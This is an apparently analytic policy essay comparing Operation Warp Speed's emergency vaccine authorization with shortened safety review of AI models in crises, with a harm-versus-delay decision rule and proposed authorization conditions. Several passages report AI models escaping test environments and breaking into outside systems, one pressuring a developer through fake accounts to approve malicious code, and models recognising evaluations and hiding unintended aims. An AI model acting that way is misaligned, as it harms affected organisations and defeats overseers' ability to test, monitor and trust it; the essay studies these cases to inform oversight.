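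The case for public money is weaker for AI than it was for vaccines, because private investors were already investing heavily in AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, more than eight times what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020.

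### The same speed for oversight

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the vaccine programme as a model for stopping dangerous AI development. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so the paper proposes an international system that could block any training run using more than a set amount. Governments would license the production and export of advanced chips and keep a register of who owns them. Chipmakers could build limits into the chips to stop large unauthorized runs, and inspectors would audit data centres.

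Some who cite Operation Warp Speed as a precedent for AI safety review point to three features: a central command, funding tied to milestones, and regulators who worked alongside the companies from the start. They argue this shows that checking need not cause delay. That is partly right, since the FDA saved time by examining trial data as they arrived. But they also say the FDA kept its usual standards, although it accepted a shorter follow-up than it generally wants for a licence.

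Milestone payments would be harder to copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that almost everyone wanted a vaccine, while countries and companies have conflicting interests in AI. The government paid vaccine makers to develop a product they also hoped to sell, but to pause AI it would have to persuade companies to give up a product, which could cost far more. Money also doesn't always persuade companies, as Anthropic showed when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

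Samuel Hammond proposed a more forceful programme in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. They would have to accept safety tests and outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than the best existing ones. They could do the riskiest training only in secure government data centres, cut off from other networks. The project would also let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models and give the government a platform for training its own.

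Like Operation Warp Speed, Hammond's plan would spend public money on work that companies would not fund themselves, and would avoid slow procedures. It differs mainly in using compulsion, whereas the vaccine programme relied mostly on contracts. It would also make AI more powerful, because Hammond wants the government to train models well beyond what companies can afford, so that researchers discover the dangers years in advance. He accepts that this could produce an uncontrollable system, but would rather find out under controlled conditions.

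Two narrower proposals would add safeguards without building more powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the federal testing centre at NIST so it could give emergency assessments directly to the president. The Institute for Progress, a technology policy group, has outlined a rapid national effort to protect AI models from theft by the most capable foreign hackers.

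### Why a crisis might lead governments to bypass review

Predictions about how governments would treat AI review in a crisis are arguments with no track record, and many come from people who favour a particular policy. The few dated predictions about crash programmes cannot yet be tested. Laye's one-year prediction depended on a programme that nobody launched. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks it inevitable that the US government will take over the most advanced AI development, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock doubt his certainty in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance.

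The argument for expecting governments to bypass AI safety review in a crisis is that AI would itself be a countermeasure, delay would visibly harm people, rivals would not wait, and emergency powers would make it easier to act.

The best evidence that officials would see AI as a countermeasure comes from war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Claude was already in service, so the military did not have to rush a new model through testing. The time pressure probably fell on the people checking Claude's output, and a record of waived tests would not show that.

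AI might help less in a pandemic. Winter and Bullock suggest that a powerful system could prevent one, which is possible but untested. In 2020, two or three months passed between the first laboratory work on vaccines and the first human trials. A model that designed a vaccine in a day could have saved part of that time, but trials and manufacturing would still have taken most of the year.

Officials would also need a reason to prefer an unreviewed model to a reviewed one. The FDA cannot issue an EUA if an adequate, approved alternative is available, and a sensible official would likewise check whether a reviewed AI model was adequate. Several companies now release new models every few months, so the best reviewed model may be only slightly worse than the newest. Officials would be most tempted to skip review just after a large jump in ability.

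The harm to people from delaying an AI model may be less visible than the argument assumes. By December 2020, trials had shown how well the vaccines worked, so it was clear that more people would die if they were delayed. It would be hard to estimate how many people would die because a hospital waited two weeks for an AI model. However, the authorization of hydroxychloroquine suggests that officials may not need such an estimate.

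Politicians often argue that rivals would not wait. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops safety rules to win the AI race and plans to restore them later from a position of strength. He disputes the assumptions behind this strategy, arguing that the lead would not last because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules need not slow companies down, citing a federal pilot in which 67 percent of participants said that a framework for managing AI risks had streamlined their work. He adds that weaker oversight would leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

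Abiri's evidence is stronger against permanent deregulation than against a short waiver. A lead of a few months matters little in a long rivalry, but it could matter in a war as short as the 38-day campaign against Iran. The pilot is also weak evidence about work under a wartime deadline. Governments might drop the rules even if doing so would be a mistake. Abiri himself thinks the idea of dropping them survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories, which is a reason to expect governments to bypass the rules.

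Competition can also weaken a review that still takes place. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that arms-race thinking leads officials to accept more risk and approve systems that would not meet established safety engineering standards. Officials would then have lowered the safety threshold without granting a waiver.

Wilkinson and colleagues studied emergency powers in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They found that authority tends to concentrate in a crisis, which lets some officials bypass those who could normally block a decision. But governments mostly used existing procedures. The United States has almost no binding review of civilian AI for such procedures to suspend.

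For military AI, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and the deployment of new models within a month. It also calls for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither puts an office in charge of this nor funds it.

Ordering agencies to hurry may not make them much faster. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that wider adoption now depends more on trained staff, clear policies and infrastructure than on removing more rules. They also warn that operators distrust models whose faults nobody has identified and avoid using them in the field. Cutting tests could therefore delay a model's use in the field.

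### Why governments might keep or tighten review

Crises have often led to stricter rules. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster produced binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis led to tougher requirements for banks. WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies.

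These examples don't rule out a bypass, because the stricter rules may come later. In the financial crisis, governments first guaranteed and bailed out the banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision in the United States, passed in July 2010, almost two years after the worst of the panic. A government could similarly waive AI tests during an emergency and tighten them afterwards.

Some crises change little, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. COVID-19 drew attention to the risk that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing with few restrictions in August 2025. They also note that the United States responded to the 11 September 2001 attacks by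 overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, something some officials had already wanted to do. A crisis may therefore help whichever group has a plan ready, including one that wants faster AI deployment.

Fear of blame could make officials more careful. David Sencer lost his post over the 1976 swine flu campaign, and an AI system that gave thousands of hospital patients the wrong dose could also end careers. But officials have less reason to fear blame when secrecy makes it harder to trace the harm to a decision, as in war, or when nobody is clearly responsible for safety, as under NSPM-11.

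Developers may refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but that might not stop a determined government. On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having several suppliers raises the chance that at least one will agree, just as backing several vaccines raised the chance that at least one would work. If each of seven alternative suppliers had a 70 percent chance of refusing a request, and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would refuse would be only about 8 percent (0.7^7). A joint commitment like the vaccine makers' 2020 pledge would make a unanimous refusal much more likely.

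Suppliers may also have to refuse early. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China*, NSPM-11 bans "kill switches" that would let a supplier turn off a model the military was using. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* says more generally that when a private contract is the last safeguard, political pressure can make its terms negotiable.

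### When AI is the remedy and when it is the cause

Much of this disagreement comes from imagining different crises. People who expect governments to bypass safety review usually imagine an emergency that AI could help solve. In most of the examples of stricter rules, the industry or technology had caused harm before governments regulated it. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these arguments.

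| Crisis | What officials would want | Likely pressure on AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Help with drug design and hospital planning | Faster, if an unreleased model is clearly better |
| War | Intelligence analysis, targeting and logistics | Faster, often in secret |
| Attack with an AI-designed pathogen | New treatments, and limits on similar models | Faster for medical use, stricter for public access |
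| Wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Tools that find and repair software flaws | Faster for defenders, stricter for public access |
| AI failure in banks or a power grid | Shutdown and repair | Stricter |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Containment | Stricter |

A pathogen designed with AI would create pressure both to tighten AI safety review and to shorten it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies reacting to such an attack by asking to rush ahead with a better "pandemic-defense AI". The companies would stand to gain from this argument, but it could still be correct, because the knowledge that helps someone design a virus may also help design a treatment.

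Limiting who can use a model is a compromise between waiting and a general release. Winter and Bullock mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Such a model could help defenders repair their systems or attackers break into them. During a wave of cyberattacks, officials could ask the developer to give it first to hospitals and power companies. The FDA can similarly limit an emergency product to certain patients.

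Harm from AI does not always lead to binding rules. After AI models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, President Trump announced an "AI Force" to defend the industry against its political opponents (Yildirim 2026, *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force*). Nine days later, he signed the voluntary White House accord.

A government might also overreact to harm from AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. IFP responded in August, warning that public pressure could otherwise produce badly designed measures, such as a ban on AI data centres, which would hold back useful applications along with dangerous research. It proposed setting thresholds in advance and, if a company crossed one, moving its staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work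 or practical uses of AI.

### Preparing before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before an AI crisis, give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and define what would trigger those powers. They also recommend technical means of shutting down a model. Governments can use prepared powers quickly, but the conditions on those powers matter just as much. A trigger that permits action without an end date could make it easier to bypass safety review.

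Winter and Bullock call their approach "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They would require companies to report on their models, support independent audits and protect employees who reveal dangers. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to respond less harshly in an emergency. Such a government could probably also shorten a review more safely, because its staff would already know the model.

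Their case for nearly unlimited spending is less convincing. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify the cost many times over. That reasoning would support almost any proposal, so it is little help in choosing between them. IFP asks more concretely for at least $84 million a year for the testing centre at NIST, less than 1 percent of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020.

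In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to identify what a government would need in a crisis without predicting which crisis will come. They cite Britain's pandemic plans, which focused on influenza and did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Their scenarios cover AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each government capability, they ask whether it would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

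In a pilot study, researchers found governments least prepared for loss of control and concentration of power. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitutes, so a single gap could make the response fail. For biological attacks and cyberattacks, governments could rely more on existing institutions. These results are very tentative, because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and assigned the ratings themselves.

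All of these scenarios involve harm from AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues also focus on crises that AI causes. Neither plan covers a natural pandemic or a conventional war in which officials want to use an unfinished model, although officials would probably be more tempted to skip review then.

Governments could adapt a method from *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) for shortened safety reviews. Under this method, developers would announce in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities, which results call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards will be. Officials could add a list of tests that a model must pass even in an emergency, and restrictions on its use until the remaining tests are finished. The FDA set a requirement of this kind when it published its minimum efficacy for COVID-19 vaccines before any phase 3 results.

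Someone would still have to carry out the tests. LawAI, the institute that Winter directs, reported in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that the US government had too few AI security specialists for a major crisis. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. LawAI proposes a reserve corps of outside experts who already have clearances and train together. Without one, an agency that started recruiting testers when the campaign against Iran began would probably not have had them in place before the campaign ended.

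## Where the comparison between vaccines and AI holds and fails

Suppose officials must choose between releasing a product now and releasing it after T more days of review. Let B be the benefit lost per day of waiting and q the chance that the product has a serious fault that earlier tests missed. Let d be the chance that the extra review finds the fault, and H the harm if it does not. Waiting costs B × T. On average it prevents q × d × H, because it helps only if there is a fault and the reviewers find it. Releasing now is therefore better when

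B × T > q × d × H

The three examples below use invented numbers and count both benefit and harm in lives. In each, B is 1,000 lives a day and T is 30 days.

| Invented example | q | d | H | Cost of waiting | Harm prevented by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 5% | 50% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 500 | Release |
| AI system, large possible harm | 1% | 30% | 5 million | 30,000 | 15,000 | Release |
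| AI system, catastrophic possible harm | 1% | 30% | 100 million | 30,000 | 300,000 | Wait |

The case for releasing the vaccine holds even if the estimates are far off, because waiting would have to prevent 60 times as much harm to change the answer. The first AI example is much closer, and the answer would change if q were a little over 2 percent. With q at 1 percent and d at 30 percent, the two sides are equal when H is 10 million. People who disagree about releasing AI early in an emergency may simply disagree about whether a fault could do that much damage, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

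A safety review can delay the use of an AI model by less time than the review takes. In 2020, factories made vaccines while the trials were still running, and hospitals could likewise connect a model to their systems and train staff while testers examined it. If that preparation took 30 days anyway, a 30-day review at the same time would add no delay, so no lives would be lost to waiting.

### A defined endpoint and open-ended uses

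Success for a COVID-19 vaccine meant fewer cases of the disease. Phase 3 trials measured this directly, so officials had a good basis for estimating B. A general-purpose AI model has no single endpoint. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute arguing that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law and reveals little about how well someone would practise it. The essay concludes that the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build a particular application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. A health minister therefore could not use high benchmark scores to estimate how many lives a model could save.

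Open-ended use also makes faults harder to find, because testers have to guess what people will do. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns.

Even a narrow tool can pass a test that misses its flaws. Epic's sepsis predictor, which missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, had looked accurate in the company's own checks. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in those checks the tool relied partly on the doctor's diagnosis. Another month of testing on the same records would probably not have exposed the mistake, but a short trial on new patients might have. The value of d can depend more on the kind of test than on its length.

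A government can avoid much of this difficulty by authorizing narrow uses separately. A model that reads lung scans has an endpoint almost as clear as a vaccine's, since researchers can compare its findings with later diagnoses. Officials could permit that use and still prohibit using the same model to choose drug doses. But a general-purpose model with access to a hospital's records may be able to do both, so the hospital would have to restrict both the data and systems the model can access and what staff may ask it to do.

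### Scattered harms and a fault in every copy

Suppose 100 million people receive a vaccine, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being seriously harmed. About 1,000 people will be harmed, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than about 60. Now suppose the same number of people depend on an AI system with a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would harm 100,000 of them at once. The average is again 1,000, so a decision rule based on average harm gives both cases the same weight. Yet a government can find hospital beds and compensation for 1,000 injured people over several months, and might be overwhelmed by 100,000 in a day. It could reasonably treat the second risk as worse, even though the averages are equal.

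A fault shared by every copy of an AI system may also give less warning than a fault in a vaccine. Vaccine injuries occur one at a time, so doctors can notice the first few and protect people who have not yet had a dose. The AI fault might do nothing until an unusual input or an attacker triggers it in every copy. Months of smooth operation would then be weak evidence of safety, because the trigger might not have occurred yet.

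Vaccines and AI can both cause either widespread or scattered harm, so the difference is one of degree. If a COVID-19 vaccine had made later infections worse, as researchers feared it might, it could have harmed a great many people in the same winter. Many AI errors, such as a wrong answer about one patient in 10,000, are as scattered as vaccine side effects.

Safeguards can also contain a shared fault. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A power company could similarly return control to its staff whenever an AI system tried to act outside set limits. It could also use unrelated models at different sites, for the same reason that Operation Warp Speed backed vaccines built on different technologies.

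### Stopping doses, withdrawing models and changing them

Clinics could stop giving the Janssen vaccine within a day, but nobody could remove it from people who had already received it. By contrast, a company that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once and replace it with an older version, which can greatly reduce H. If a fault harmed 1,000 people a day, withdrawal after three days would limit the harm to 3,000 people, compared with 365,000 after a year.

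The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law would treat limits on AI, discusses separate approvals for training a model, offering hosted access to it and releasing its weights. An emergency might justify early hosted access, but it would almost never justify releasing the weights early, because the copies would remain available after the emergency ended.

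Quick withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the fault. In some of Anthropic's security tests, a configuration error gave models internet access in what was meant to be a closed simulation, and they entered other organisations' systems. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such cases, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. The search had missed another set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered a fourth case in August, while preparing material for outside evaluators. That incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months, although the company could have stopped the model in minutes. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

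Some harm is done before anyone can react. Withdrawing a model does not recover stolen files or erase a pathogen design from a user's notes. Withdrawal can also be dangerous if a hospital no longer has enough staff to work without the model.

Vaccines and AI models also differ in how much they change after testing. A vaccine maker must show that each lot matches the others, so the trial results of December 2020 still applied to doses made the following spring. AI developers revise their models often, and customers adapt them further. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that such adaptation can weaken a model's safety features or make it perform worse. A test result may therefore be a poor guide to the version in use six months later.

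Updating also lets a developer fix a fault in days. Flu vaccine licensing may offer a workable compromise, because the FDA licensed the 2009 pandemic vaccines as new strains of existing products. Officials could similarly accept a minor correction to an AI model after repeating a few tests, and require a fuller review of a new model. They would need to define "minor" carefully, since a change meant to improve one task can affect others.

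### What another month of testing would find

Being in a clinical trial does not change how a volunteer's heart responds to a vaccine, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than it otherwise would. Reviewers could then test the model for another month and still miss faults that would appear in ordinary use.

During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones had behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. Better training would mean that q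 has fallen, while awareness would mean that d has fallen and q may be as high as before.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, takes the more pessimistic view much further. It argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. This seems too strong as a judgement on testing in general, because a model that miscalculates a dose will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. The worry applies mainly to misalignment, especially to a model that would hide aims its developers did not intend.

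Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of d. It argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected in the company's models. Four narrower claims supported this, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Together the four are stronger than one alone only if they do not share a weakness, and the report acknowledged a weakness that two of them may share. Models might recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believed, which could undermine both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones.

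Three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, then reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In October, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

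This is fairly direct evidence that d is low, or at least unknown, for hidden misalignment. It is especially worrying in a crisis, because officials would be most tempted to rush the review of a model far more capable than its predecessors, and METR's main reason for reassurance would no longer apply to such a model.

The review is limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without testing the models for this purpose. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

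Outside reviewers have found errors in companies' reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic, in an earlier assessment of whether its models could automate research, had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In November, a team with much more access examined the August report's section on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews of the August report appeared two to three months after it, so a government that allowed only 30 days might get a shallower check. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities relevant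 to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

None of this gives a number for d, but the decision does not always depend on its exact value. Suppose q is 1 percent, waiting would lead to 30,000 deaths, and d could be anything from 5 to 50 percent. Release is better throughout that range if H is below 6 million, and waiting is better throughout if H is above 60 million. The choice depends on the quality of the review only when H is between those two figures.

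A low d makes the rule favour earlier release. If reviewers have no chance of finding a fault, waiting for them prevents no harm, so the rule favours releasing the model immediately, even though being impossible to check makes it no safer. The rule compares two release dates and leaves out the option of not releasing the model at all. In the catastrophic example, the expected harm from release is 1 percent of 100 million, or 1 million lives, while the model would save at most 300,000 lives if the crisis lasted 300 days. Even if a 30-day review found no fault, the chance of one would fall only to about 0.7 percent, which still means an expected 700,000 deaths against 270,000 lives saved. On those numbers, officials should keep the model out of use until they have better tests or a way to reduce H.

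### Lives lost to delay

Supporters of early release can fairly reply that delay also causes deaths. Delaying the American vaccination campaign by a month would probably have caused more than 10,000 additional deaths. People who die during a review matter as much as those harmed by a faulty product, and the rule gives both groups equal weight.

The reply requires some evidence that the product works, which officials had for the vaccines but not for hydroxychloroquine. Delaying that drug would have caused no deaths. If an AI system has only a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a day, B is 100 and a 30-day delay means 3,000 lives lost on average. That is less than the 15,000 in the milder AI example, so waiting becomes better than release.

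B should also count only what the new model adds. If hospitals can already use an older, reviewed model that would save 900 of those 1,000 lives, each day of delay leads to 100 deaths that the new model would have prevented.

### What an emergency authorization for AI would need

American law does not require approval for AI models, so an emergency authorization would currently have no requirement to relax. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of such importance. They expect a carefully drafted approval scheme to survive a free speech challenge, but warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Until Congress acts, a government could apply similar conditions to the models it buys and to those that hospitals and power companies use.

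The better vaccine decisions suggest conditions for emergency authorization of an AI model. A named official should first publish a finding that a particular emergency exists and that no reviewed model can meet the need. Competition with another country should not be enough, because it has no obvious end.

Officials should also publish the minimum evidence they will require before they know which company will apply, as the FDA did for vaccines in June 2020. This will be harder for AI because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much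 of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view.

A realistic minimum would cover one use and could require a trial with the intended users, a comparison with the best reviewed alternative, and an attempt by outsiders to make the model misbehave in that setting. An agency could issue it as guidance, which is quicker to change than a regulation. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly want regulators to be able to revise limits on computing power quickly, because progress soon makes any fixed figure obsolete.

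Publishing the results may conflict with commercial secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An emergency authorization could require at least that much, so that readers would know where they had to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

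Use should be limited to named organisations and tasks, with the developer hosting the model. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, which requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents. For an AI model, this could mean cutting it off from outside networks and making its weights hard to steal. Officials could also introduce the model at randomly chosen sites first and compare them with the remaining sites for a few weeks, which would help to show the model's benefit and its faults.

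Incident reporting would do for AI what safety monitoring did for the vaccines. Gailmard and colleagues list what designers of a reporting system must decide: which events people report, what information they give, who reports, how soon, who receives the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events and keeping the rest voluntary, because a vague duty to report everything would produce a lot of poor data. Developers should also disclose how much people use the model, because ten reported failures could reflect either a dangerous system or heavy use.

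Reporting deadlines matter because companies may be slow to disclose. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began escaping their test environments in May and breaking into other companies' systems in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the full seriousness became clear only in August. The three writers want AI development to stop, and they present the events in the worst light, but a gap of that length would be unacceptable during an emergency authorization. Painter (2026) likewise urged in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers have reliable information about what AI systems have done. A rule could give developers and users 24 hours to report a severe event and longer to explain it.

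An authorization should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the developer has completed the missing tests. Section 564 sets no such deadline for individual products. A short limit would suit AI better because the model and its alternatives change quickly.

Finally, some public body must be able to revoke the authorization. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the road safety agency can already act against unsafe products in their fields, including products that contain AI. No federal agency has a comparable power over general-purpose models. Even if future legislation created that power, it could make revocation difficult. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that a leaked draft bill by Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block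 a model. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. If regulators stated from the start that the authorization was temporary and revocable, a developer would probably have weaker grounds to sue when it ended.

### A model for designing drugs in a pandemic

Suppose a new virus is spreading and a company has an unreleased model that seems unusually good at designing antiviral drugs. The normal evaluation will take another 30 days, a number invented for this example.

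A successful drug would save 500 lives a day, and the model has a 20 percent chance of finding one that existing tools would miss. B is therefore 100 lives a day, and a month's delay would mean 3,000 more deaths. This assumes that starting design a month earlier would finish the drug a month earlier, which may be optimistic if laboratories or trial sites are already full.

If the model designs a useless or toxic drug, animal studies and clinical trials should reveal the problem before the public takes the drug. A weakness in the model's safeguards would be more serious if it let a skilled user obtain a dangerous pathogen. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of such a weakness, the extra month has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and a release to the general public could lead to 1 million deaths if it went undetected. Waiting would then prevent 10,000 deaths on average, so the company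 should not release the model to everyone.

If the company instead gave access only to 20 vetted laboratories, the weakness would be just as likely, but far fewer people could exploit it, and H might fall to 50,000. Waiting would then prevent 500 deaths but lead to 3,000 others. The laboratories should therefore get the model now, while the public waits for the rest of the evaluation.

Under one possible authorization, the health secretary would declare the emergency and name the virus. The developer would show that the model could identify effective drugs for an older virus that had been left out of its training data, and that it did so better than the best tool already reviewed. Government testers would spend a few days trying to get dangerous designs from the model under the same conditions as the laboratories. Each laboratory would use a hosted version, record every request and not be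 allowed to let the model order materials by itself.

The safeguards would be the hardest condition to get right. Filters that block questions about dangerous viruses may also block legitimate work on an antiviral, so the laboratories would probably need exemptions from some filters. Such exemptions can become large. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The authorization should therefore list each exemption, the people it covers and the date it ends, and someone outside the company should check that the remaining filters are on.

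A laboratory would have to report any dangerous design the model produced, any attempt to use the model for another purpose and any action the model took without permission. One confirmed dangerous design should suspend access everywhere until the testers understood the case. The authorization would lapse after 90 days unless the full evaluation was complete. Researchers could still develop the compounds they had already found, which the FDA would judge like any other drug.

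Early access is defensible here in large part because of that later check. If a hospital used the same model to set doses for patients in intensive care, a mistake could reach the patient within minutes, with only a tired nurse or doctor to catch it. The pandemic would be equally urgent, but officials would need much better evidence about the model before allowing that use.
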